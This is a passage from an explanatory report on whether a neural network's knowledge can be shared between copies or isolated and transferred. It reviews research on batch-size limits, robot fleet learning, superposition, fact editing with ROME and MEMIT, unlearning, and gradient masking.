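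The point at which this happens is the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) defines it as the batch size above which the best error the model can reach gets significantly worse. The definition assumes a fixed amount of text, so larger batches mean fewer steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues derived from experiments:

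critical batch in tokens = 22.91 × (total training tokens)^0.47

For the 1.1 trillion tokens of the Covenant run, this gives about 10.5 million tokens per step. If each copy reads 390,000 tokens per step, every added copy contributes its full share up to about 27 copies, and the run used at most 20. With 27 copies, training would take about 104,000 steps. With 270, the same text would last only 10,400 steps, and the model would probably end up worse or need much more text to catch up. Hinton's thousands of copies are still possible if each reads less per step. If each read only one passage of 2,048 tokens, there would be room for about 5,100.

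The formula is only a rough guide. It describes copies that exchange at every step, and applying it to a trillion tokens extrapolates well beyond the 2025 study, which used it for training runs of up to 152 billion. The limit also depends on the training method. For 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives about 1.2 million tokens per step, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* found almost no loss at 2 million.

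Developers can use more copies in longer training runs, but by the formula, 100 times as much text raises the limit only about ninefold. They also don't need all the copies from the beginning. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) describes the common practice of starting with small batches and enlarging them in stages, which Meta used for its model Llama 3 405B.

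DiLoCo showed the same diminishing returns when copies rarely exchanged updates. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one copy to 15.18 with four, 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with sixteen. With 64 copies, which processed four times as much text as sixteen, it was 14.96. A single copy trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72, so the model had not reached its limit.

### Robots that pool their experience

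Pooling what they learn is especially useful for robots, because each one can practise only as fast as its arms move. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 96 two-armed robots of the same model, all running copies of one network. People first trained the network with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised on their own, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table.

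The robots sent recordings of their attempts, rather than gradients, to a central trainer, which trained the network on the successful ones and sent the new weights back. When a robot failed, the trainer took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end, searched the successful attempts for similar moments and trained on those more often. In a test with 16 robots, switching this search off reduced the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

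Those figures are for the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. The researchers tested every version in 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed any recordings. The network succeeded in 79.2% of trials before the robots began to practise on their own, and in 98.3% after training with 96 robots. Training with only eight robots made it worse than at the start, both on this task and on assembling a stool, possibly because eight robots had not recorded enough successes to cover the ways they failed.

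Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of extra data, but the purpose of using a fleet is to collect more data in the same time. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, which would have taken a single robot nearly four weeks without a break.

With 16 robots, success was highest when they received new weights every 500 training steps. It fell to 75.0% when they received them more often, every 100 steps, perhaps because they then had too little time to gather experience with each version.

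### What the copies must have in common

Like any averaging of weights, pooling requires copies with the same architecture. The copies must also start from the same weights, but these can be random. When Douillard and colleagues gave all the copies the same random weights, the final perplexity was only about 0.1 worse than when they started from trained weights. The copies can also run on different hardware, as the experiment with faster and slower chips showed.

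The copies must exchange what they learn often enough to remain nearly the same network. In these experiments, exchanging every 24 to 500 steps was enough, and waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges did only mild damage.

Finally, every copy needs a training signal, a measure of how good its outputs were. In ordinary language-model training, the next word of the text provides that signal, and in the robots' case people graded their attempts. A chatbot that answers a customer's question usually gets no such signal, and without one it has no gradient to contribute.

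The company can meet all these conditions if it decides before training that both copies should learn both documents. This is in effect the same as training one model on everything and then copying it. If A and B have already finished training separately, it is too late for regular exchanges, and the engineers can only work with the two finished sets of weights.

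## Why might one piece of knowledge be hard to lift out of a network?

Suppose the company's engineers missed the chance to train both copies together, and now want to find the part of copy A that holds the pump manual and copy only that part into copy B. This is hard because the manual usually doesn't have its own weights. Hinton, who later argued that identical copies can share what they learn, helped explain why in the 1980s.

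### Patterns instead of places

The simplest way to build a network would be to give each thing it represents its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes a less obvious scheme, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and every unit is part of the patterns for many things.

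A pattern exists only while it is active. The network stores weights that can rebuild the pattern from a partial description, such as "an intelligent actor who is also a politician". Each weight helps to rebuild many patterns, so it is "impossible to point to a particular place" that holds the memory of one item.

A network can store a new pattern without wiping out the old ones by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes all help the new pattern, so their effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and some hinder, so their effects mostly cancel.

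The scheme can represent many items with few units. If each item has its own unit, 20 units that are either on or off can represent only 20 items. The same units have 2²⁰ possible patterns, or just over a million, although a network that used them all would confuse many of them.

Its other advantage is generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the effects of the chimpanzee pattern. Because the gorilla pattern is similar, the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes weaken the link between liking onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, so the network then predicts a liking for onions mostly in chimpanzees.

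Hinton and colleagues point out that the same effect is called interference when it is unwelcome, as when a network has to memorise a list of unrelated items. Designers could prevent it by giving every item a pattern at right angles to all the others, but then nothing the network learned about chimpanzees would carry over to gorillas.

Extraction is already ambiguous here, because the network's guess about gorillas came from the same weight changes as the fact about chimpanzees. An engineer who removes the fact has to decide what should happen to the guess.

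However, the knowledge need not be spread over the entire network. According to the 1986 chapter, very different kinds of things are probably represented in separate modules, with distributed patterns inside each module. The chapter calls such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". This fits the small groups of components that Elhelo and colleagues found for single facts.

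### A memory with two weights

A network with two weights is small enough to show exactly what goes wrong. It receives a cue made of two numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. Its weights are (3, 4), and they hold two facts about the pump. The cue (1, 0) asks how many bolts hold the cover, and the cue (0.6, 0.8) asks how many litres of oil the pump takes:

bolts: 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3

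oil: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

An engineer wants to delete the fact about the bolts, so that its cue gives 0, while keeping the fact about the oil. The bolts cue uses only the first weight, so she sets that weight to zero. This deletes the fact, but the oil answer drops from 5 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

She could have avoided the damage by also raising the second weight to 6.25. With the first weight at 0, the oil answer is 0.8 times the second weight, so it would have stayed at 5.

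| Weights | Answer about bolts | Answer about oil |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the original | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 4), first weight set to zero | 0 | 3.2 |
| (0, 6.25), clean deletion | 0 | 5 |
| (3, −2.25), the bolts fact alone | 3 | 0 |

To find 6.25, she had to know the oil cue, which she couldn't have worked out from the weights (3, 4). With the same weights but an oil cue of (0.8, 0.6), the original answer would have been 4.8 and the clean deletion would have been (0, 8). In a language model, the corresponding cues are all the other questions the model can answer, and nobody has a complete list.

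Subtracting the clean deletion from the original weights leaves (3, −2.25), the update that carries only the bolts fact. It gives 3 for the bolts and 0 for the oil. It looks like a part she could install in another network.

Suppose the receiver has the weights (0, 7) and stores under the cue (0, 1) the fact that the port's cranes stand at berth 7. Adding the update gives (3, 4.75). The receiver now answers correctly that the cover has 3 bolts, but its answer about the berth has changed from 7 to 4.75.

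For this receiver, the right update would have been (3, 0), which adds the bolts fact and leaves the berth fact unchanged. But subtracting (3, 0) from the sender is the clumsy deletion that damaged its knowledge of the oil. So the engineer should take different numbers out of the sender than she should put into the receiver, and neither pair is the bolts fact itself. The receiver doesn't need the −2.25, which only protects the sender's knowledge of the oil.

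Real updates can have the same flaw. If copy A already knew about the oil, starting at (0, 6.25), and then learned about the bolts without forgetting the oil, its update would be (3, −2.25).

The problem is worse for a receiver that already stores both the oil and berth facts. Those two facts require the weights (−1, 7), which give the wrong answer, −1, for the bolts. Correcting that answer makes at least one of the other two wrong, because two weights can't store three independent facts.

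Facts can overlap much less in a large network. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 weights typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.6 for the cues for bolts and oil, so removing one fact would hardly disturb an unrelated one. But the engineers want to move a whole manual. In a simple memory of this kind, 10,000 random disturbances of 1% each would add up to roughly 100%, because the total of random errors grows with the square root of their number. Related facts also overlap more than random ones, because the overlap lets the network generalise from one to another.

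### More features than units

The same crowding occurs in a network's activations. A "feature" is something a network detects in its input, such as a mention of a worn bearing. If a network has to represent more features than it has units, it cannot give each feature its own unit, or even a direction at right angles to all the others. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks then store the features in overlapping directions.

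For example, two units can hold three features. A worn bearing might produce the activations (1, 0), refrigerated cargo (−0.5, 0.87) and French text (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a unit in the next layer uses that feature's two activations as its weights and, as units usually do, turns negative sums into zero. When only the worn bearing is present, its reading is 1. The sums for the other two features are −0.5, so their readings are zero and the network makes no error.

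When a worn bearing and refrigerated cargo occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both readings drop to about 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. Most features a language model can detect are absent from most sentences, so the model can work with many overlaps.

Single units are hard to interpret under this scheme because each responds to several unrelated things, but the features themselves may still be separable. Suppose a network with two units has only two features and stores them in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so an engineer who knows them can delete one feature without changing the other.

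Overlapping directions need more care. In the example with three features, deleting the direction for the worn bearing would cut the reading for refrigerated cargo from 1 to 0.75. The engineer can do better by first checking whether the worn bearing is present and subtracting it only if it is. When only refrigerated cargo is present, the bearing's reading is zero, so she subtracts nothing.

The best-known method of finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Researchers at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) notes that studies using these autoencoders have identified features with a single meaning, most of them spread across many dimensions. More recent work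 has found that language models' activations for numbers, days of the week and colours form orderly curved shapes.

These methods describe a network's activations, usually only approximately. They can show that copy A has detected a worn bearing, but the company needs the weights that connect that detection to the correct seal, and those weights are also used for other features. The engineers would then have to fit the weights into copy B, which raises Wolfram's problem again, because the same direction has to mean the same thing in both networks. If the networks were trained separately, their units may not be in a corresponding order.

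### Two networks that draw the same skull

Superposition explains tangled knowledge as the result of a network having too little room. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training also tangles knowledge unnecessarily. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one, such as one for adding bricks and another for adding apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind it.

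Both faults would make a clean transfer harder. If the knowledge is fractured, an engineer who copies one mechanism misses the others. If it is entangled, she also copies something she didn't want.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website on which people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that computed the colour of each point from its position and its distance from the centre. A visitor saw 15 pictures and selected one or more as parents. The software then made altered copies of their networks, changing weights and sometimes adding units, and showed the next 15 pictures. Visitors didn't need a goal, and they could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

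Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in conventional layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps, it drew practically the same skull. The evolved weights showed that this layout could hold an orderly solution, so a lack of capacity cannot explain any disorder in the trained network.

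Because the network's only input is a position, any unit's output can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network builds the two halves separately out of irregular patches, and the pattern becomes symmetric only at the output.

They also varied single weights and watched the pictures change. In the evolved skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Varying a weight in the trained skull distorted the image and broke its symmetry. In the trained apple, a weight that changed the size of the fruit also changed its stem.

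The researchers chose printed examples that flattered each method but were still typical, and published the full set online. They also checked whether the trained network was orderly in some other set of directions, as the argument about superposition would allow. Rearranging each layer's activations along their main directions of variation helped only a little. When they changed weights along random directions, the evolved skull still varied sensibly, while the trained one still lost its shape. A network trained with a more common type of unit was similarly disordered.

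The route a network takes to a result may matter more than the method, such as gradient descent, used to change its weights. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything looked like a face, so later features could build on it. When researchers in 2011 used the same evolutionary software to evolve networks directly toward finished Picbreeder images, the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

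In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by theoretical argument. Very different internal mechanisms can fit the same observations, so training on observations does little to favor one whose parts can be changed separately. Thomas leaves experiments for later work.

### From small pictures to language models

The skull example shows that a network can behave perfectly and still be disorganized inside, but not how often this happens in large models. Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of network in detail for only three pictures, and people had bred the orderly networks, probably with a preference for symmetry. Each trained network also saw only one image. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls would benefit much more from learning once that skulls are symmetric. The researchers raise this possibility but leave it open.

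Some hints come from language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, perhaps because it had learned a single way to add, or perhaps because it had learned enough separate ones. In 2025, ChatGPT's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's hand.

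Such failures fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, because each question was tried only three times and a model may fail on a rare request for other reasons. Studies of models' internals are more informative. One found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, each for a specific arrangement of pieces. Another found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers near 40 and 50.

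However, other researchers have found that models represent numbers, days and colours in orderly shapes. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are UFOs Real?* that both findings may be right, because models may form orderly representations of subjects that their training covers thoroughly and fractured ones of subjects that it covers thinly. If so, the engineers' pump manual is probably a difficult case, since training is likely to cover such a niche subject thinly.

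Sheppard and colleagues also caution against treating every unit with several meanings as a sign of disorder. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, think superposition probably results from fractured and entangled wiring. This disagreement matters for extraction. If networks tangle their knowledge because they lack room, storing so much in so few units requires some overlap. If they tangle it because of how they learn, a better training method could make the knowledge easier to separate.

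### Training a network to be tidier

Sheppard and colleagues tried to build such a method. They add a helper network, which they call a unified factored organizer. It receives the main network's activations, squeezes them down to a few numbers and tries to rebuild the originals. Regular patterns survive this much better than irregular ones. The main network therefore trains on a combined error:

total error = error on the task + λ × the helper's rebuilding error

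The number λ sets how much tidiness counts. The helper also learns, but only from the activations it already rebuilds best. If it learned from the messy ones too, it might adapt to them, and training would then push the main network less to tidy them.

They tried this on the Picbreeder butterfly. Ordinary training again produced irregular, asymmetric patterns. With the helper, more units had symmetric patterns or picked out the butterfly's main shape, though the result varied with the random starting weights. The network also drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse.

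For a numerical test, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, which means using only remainders after division by 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In this kind of task, a network often memorises its training problems early and only much later starts to solve problems it has never seen. This delayed success is known as grokking.

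The comparison runs used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small and is known to speed up grokking. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems. Adding the best version of the helper reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the helper reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs with the helper did not reach that accuracy within the limit of four million steps. Another version of the helper succeeded in only one of eight runs.

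These figures count only the main network's training steps, not the extra computing for the helper. Some of the benefit may come simply from squeezing the activations, since a helper with random, untrained weights still cut the median to 33,000 steps in one version.

A network that finds the general rule sooner has probably formed a better representation of division. But the experiments measured how regular the patterns were and how fast the network learned, not whether an engineer could move one piece of its knowledge elsewhere. The method has also been tested only on small networks, and the researchers expect that larger ones will need an adapted version.

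### Cutting away everything else

Another way to isolate a skill is to delete the rest of the network and see whether the skill still works. Michaud and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task designed so that the skills didn't need to share anything.

Each input was a string of zeros and ones, with six control bits that selected the problem and 18 data bits, three for each control bit. When one control bit was on, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among its three data bits was odd or even. When three were on, it had to do this for all nine of their data bits together. The researchers trained networks on two of these nine-bit problems, which shared no data bits, and on the simpler problems within them.

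They then tried to keep one of the two combined skills and remove the other. They switched off each hidden unit in turn to see how much the wanted skill depended on it, then deleted units, starting with the least important. A short round of training on the wanted skill repaired some of the damage. But in some networks, even after they had deleted as many units as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little training could also partly restore the unwanted one. In others, the unwanted skill was permanently lost. The networks differed only in their width and random starting weights, so how tangled the skills became depended partly on chance.

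The researchers could also separate the skills by training the network further on the wanted one, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole units toward zero. They could then delete more units without losing the wanted skill, and they could not bring back the unwanted one. So overlap between skills isn't always permanent. The engineers could use a similar penalty to turn copy A into a pump specialist, but it would lose its other knowledge.

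A further experiment showed that one skill can depend on others. The combined problem covered 16 data bits, in four groups of four. None of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned it within two billion examples when they trained on it alone, but 27 of 40 succeeded when they also trained on the four small problems. This is probably because the first hidden layer solves the small problems and the second combines their results. If so, anyone transplanting the combined skill would also have to transplant the small ones or find equivalents in the receiving network. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not claim that ordinary skills depend on each other so strongly.

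They also tested Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on predicting the text of Python programs. They estimated how much each component contributed to these predictions, deleted the components that seemed least important and retrained what was left. For comparison, they deleted components at random.

Choosing carefully which parts to cut gave better results at first than cutting at random, but the advantage disappeared with retraining. One test removed half the units in certain layers and a fifth of the dimensions that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the carefully cut model had returned to the original's error of about 1.3, and the randomly cut one was at 1.301. If the model had kept its knowledge of Python in a distinct set of units, random cuts should have done more lasting harm.

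That result is not decisive. The estimates of importance agreed fairly well with direct tests for the units (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all for the dimensions between layers (0.05), so a better estimate might have found components that mattered more. Retraining can also rebuild a skill, not just uncover it. And Python is a broad skill that draws on much of what a language model knows, so a single fact may be more localised.

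Cutting and retraining worked well for making small specialist models. It needed much less data to reach a given error on Python at a given size than training a new model, either from scratch or on a larger model's outputs. In a simpler test, on recognising handwritten even digits, it also produced the smallest networks that reliably reached 97% accuracy. But the method produces a separate network, so the company would get a smaller copy A for questions about pumps, while copy B would still have no knowledge about pumps.

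Whether engineers can get much better at extracting one piece of knowledge may depend on why large models are so capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model may be able to do many things because it contains many specialised mechanisms, in which case engineers should in principle be able to transfer the ones they need. Or it may use a single general method for everything. In that case, a part that dealt only with pumps, for example, would lack most of what makes the model good at answering questions about them.

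## What happened when researchers tried to change or remove particular knowledge?

For several years, researchers have been able to rewrite a single fact inside a working language model, a much smaller change than altering a broad skill such as programming in Python. They can also make a model forget much of what it knows about a whole subject, though this usually damages other knowledge too.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

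In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for the activations that a model depends on to recall a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". The first run records all the activations. The second adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong. The third adds the noise again but restores the recorded activations for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information that the answer depends on.

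They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately, and little from attention, which moves information between tokens.

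Meng and colleagues concluded that a middle feed-forward layer works like the two-weight memory, with a name as the cue and properties of the named thing as the answer. They then built an editor called ROME to rewrite such a memory. It computes a cue k by averaging the layer's activations for the name over a number of short texts. It uses gradient descent to find an output v that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, it changes the layer's table of weights W so that k produces v:

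new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here Wk is the layer's old output for the cue. C summarises the cues that the layer usually receives, and the formula uses it to limit how much the change affects the layer's outputs for them. The researchers estimated C from Wikipedia text. In the two-weight memory, with C computed from its two cues, the formula gives exactly the clean deletion, (0, 6.25).

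The researchers tested ROME on false statements, which the model was unlikely to produce already. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician". It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit. Across 7,500 such edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for practically all the original prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new statement instead reduced that figure to 40.4%.

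ROME edits only one fact at a time, but a manual contains thousands. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to edit many facts at once and spread the changes over several layers. They used the new method, MEMIT, to write 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of the rephrased ones. On similar subjects, it was right 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. The edits took about seven and a half hours, or less than three seconds per fact. When the researchers instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model scored about 50% on all three tests, no better than guessing between the two answers.

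The company could use such an editor to write facts from the pump manual into copy B. But this would not transfer anything from copy A, because an engineer has to state each fact in words and the editor computes the cue and the output from B's own activations. The editor also handles only simple statements that link a subject to a property. Meng and colleagues note that this excludes knowledge of procedures, which probably makes up much of a repair manual.

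### Why a successful edit does not show where a fact was

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, compared causal tracing results with editing results and found that the layer where tracing located a fact barely predicted which layer was best to edit. Edits could work well in layers that tracing had not identified. These findings challenged the idea, seemingly confirmed by ROME's success, that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

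A transformer's design helps explain this. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers receive only the total. An editor can therefore override a fact by adding a strong enough correction in another layer, much as a bookkeeper can correct a balance without finding the original mistake. Meng and colleagues had themselves suggested that any of the middle layers might be able to store a given fact. So an engineer at the company who finds a layer where she can change A's answer about the pump has not necessarily found what A learned from the manual.

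### Consequences and repeated edits

Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. For instance, if the pump now needs a heavier casing, copy B should raise its estimate of the port charge for a replacement. Cohen and colleagues tested this with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The editing methods of the time did not consistently change related answers. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

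This problem is easy to miss because an edited model can give the requested answer without having learned the fact. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls this surface compliance.

Edits also interfere with each other. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports tests in which researchers made one edit after another to the same model. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse as edits accumulated. A single edit was more likely to suddenly disable the model with ROME, while models edited with MEMIT declined gradually for much longer.

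Newer editors are designed for long sequences of edits, but the problem persists. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests a new editor, RoSE, on sequences of up to 40 edits. With Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE beat the other editors up to 20 edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but fell to 59.2% at 40. It held up better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it still led after 40 edits with 64.9%. These figures are not comparable with MEMIT's results for 10,000 facts, because MEMIT wrote those facts in one batch and its test only compared the probabilities of two answers, whereas RoSE's test measured how well the edited models followed instructions.

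That study focuses on edits about the same subject, which the company would need. ROME derives its cue from the subject's name, so all the facts about one pump have almost the same cue. The output for that cue must encode all of them, so a later edit can easily disturb an earlier one.

Some editing methods avoid the difficulty by leaving the original weights unchanged. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four families of methods, two of which store new facts in extra weights or in an external collection of text. These methods can work well, but they do so by keeping the new knowledge separate from the start.

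### What counts as one fact?

It is also unclear what an engineer would have to move to transfer "one fact". Meng and colleagues report that a ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says when asked for Seattle's landmark, so the engineer has to make a second edit.

Ordinary training has a similar limitation. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements of the form "A is B". The models could then answer questions that went from A to B, but generally failed at questions that went from B to A. The researchers also asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

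This makes sense if the model looks up a fact by its cue. Training on "A is B" teaches the model to produce B when given A, but doesn't require it to learn the reverse.

A model may also state a fact correctly without being able to use it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. The models could give a person's birth date, but did poorly at classifying the month as odd or even unless they had learned to write it out first. Once written, the month became part of the input, which the model could process like any other text.

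The figures for GPT-4 may no longer hold for the largest models. Their training text probably includes most popular facts in both directions. These models also often write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which helps with the second problem but less with reversal, because the model must first generate the right candidate. Answers still depend on how someone asks, however. Elhelo and colleagues found in 2026 that models often could not carry a fact from one question format to another.

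Such gaps are likely with a pump manual, because it may state which seal fits which pump only once and in one direction. A complete transfer of this one fact would have to give copy B several associations.

### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Unlearning is a more direct test of whether knowledge can be separated, because its aim is to remove one subject and keep the rest. If two subjects share much of a network, removing one should damage the other.

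Earlier studies supported this. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that every method it tested did worse when the model represented the material to forget and the material to keep in similar ways. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports the same pattern in image generators. Some methods that thoroughly removed horses from a model also spoiled its pictures of donkeys and zebras. But these studies compared different subjects within the same model, and a more entangled subject may also be harder to remove for other reasons, such as how often it occurs in the training data.

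In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, and separated biology from other subjects to a different degree in each one.

To do this, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* to put chosen knowledge into chosen weights. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, they updated only these reserved weights. For a random 10% of other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network would learn to work without them. The remaining articles trained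 the whole network as usual.

Shilov and colleagues then deleted the reserved weights, but Wybitul and colleagues kept them because they only wanted to vary how entangled biology was with everything else. They trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The more masking a model had, the further apart its activations for biology and for other text were, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

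They applied three unlearning methods to each model:

- Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at biology text while it continues to learn from other text.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the activations for biology text in random directions at one layer and holds those for other text steady.

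The researchers compared the damage to other subjects once each model's error on biology text had risen by 0.4, which corresponds to a perplexity about 50% higher. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the error on other subjects rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the model without masking. With weight divergence regularisation, it rose about three-quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped.

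They also measured the damage to medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are closely related to biology. The unlearning methods did nothing to protect these subjects. With weighted gradient ascent, the damage was again about four times smaller in the most separated models. The trend was weaker with weight divergence regularisation. There was no clear trend with RMU, although it did very little damage in any of the models.

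These results are good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, since the data and methods were the same throughout. But masking may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that heavily masked models learn less biology, so raising their error by 0.4 may not remove the same amount of knowledge as it does from the others. The models were also thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and the researchers tested them only on predicting text, not on answering questions.

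### What it costs to keep knowledge separate

Selective gradient masking shows that training can confine most of a network's knowledge of a subject to a reserved set of weights. Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights from a model of the same size and compared it with models trained without the biology articles. They expressed each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38%, for example, means ordinary training would have reached the same result with 38% less computing.

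| Subject | Biology articles left out | Related articles also left out | Masking, then deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |

(The negative penalties arise because the models without those articles spent the same computing on more text about other subjects.)

Deletion removed nearly all the biology knowledge and little general knowledge, but it considerably harmed knowledge of related subjects, partly because medicine and chemistry depend on biology. Even leaving the biology articles out of the training text, without any deletion, led to a 7% penalty on those subjects.

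The knowledge was also hard to bring back. When the researchers retrained the model on biology, it needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model. The model that had never seen biology or the related articles needed the same number, while a model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 50. RMU had evidently made much of the knowledge inaccessible without removing it from the weights.

The method does not need perfect labels either. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues reserved weights for Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights rather than the others. The leakage of Spanish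 into the rest of the network shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but that range is very narrow.

The biggest drawback is that the model learns less biology even before anything is deleted. With the reserved weights still in place, the strictest version had learned about as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15% of the computing, a penalty of 85%. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the separated knowledge rather than delete it. A looser version, which reserved more units and let biology text change some shared weights, reduced the penalty to 30%. But deletion then removed less biology knowledge, leaving a penalty of 88% instead of 99%.

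*Gradient Routing* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the approach, provides some evidence from a larger model. Researchers trained a model with 700 million weights to process 20 virology-related tokens in reserved units. After they deleted those units and did some retraining on virology, the model's error was 0.182 higher on texts related to biological weapons and 0.032 higher on general educational text, so the separation held up but was far from perfect.

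### Separating recitation from reasoning

Engineers can try to separate knowledge by subject, such as biology, or by how a model uses it. A model may recite a passage word for word, recall a fact in its own words, or reason from information in the prompt. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that these uses depend on partly different directions in the weights.

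They distinguished the directions by their curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move along a direction. Suppose one direction serves only a memorised poem, and another serves grammar. Moving the weights along the poem's direction ruins the poem but leaves 999 other passages unchanged. If the curvature is 100 for the poem and zero for the others, the average is 0.1. Moving the weights along the grammar direction slightly harms all 1,000 passages. If the curvature is 1 for each passage, the average is 1. The directions that serve only a few texts therefore look flat when curvature is averaged over many passages.

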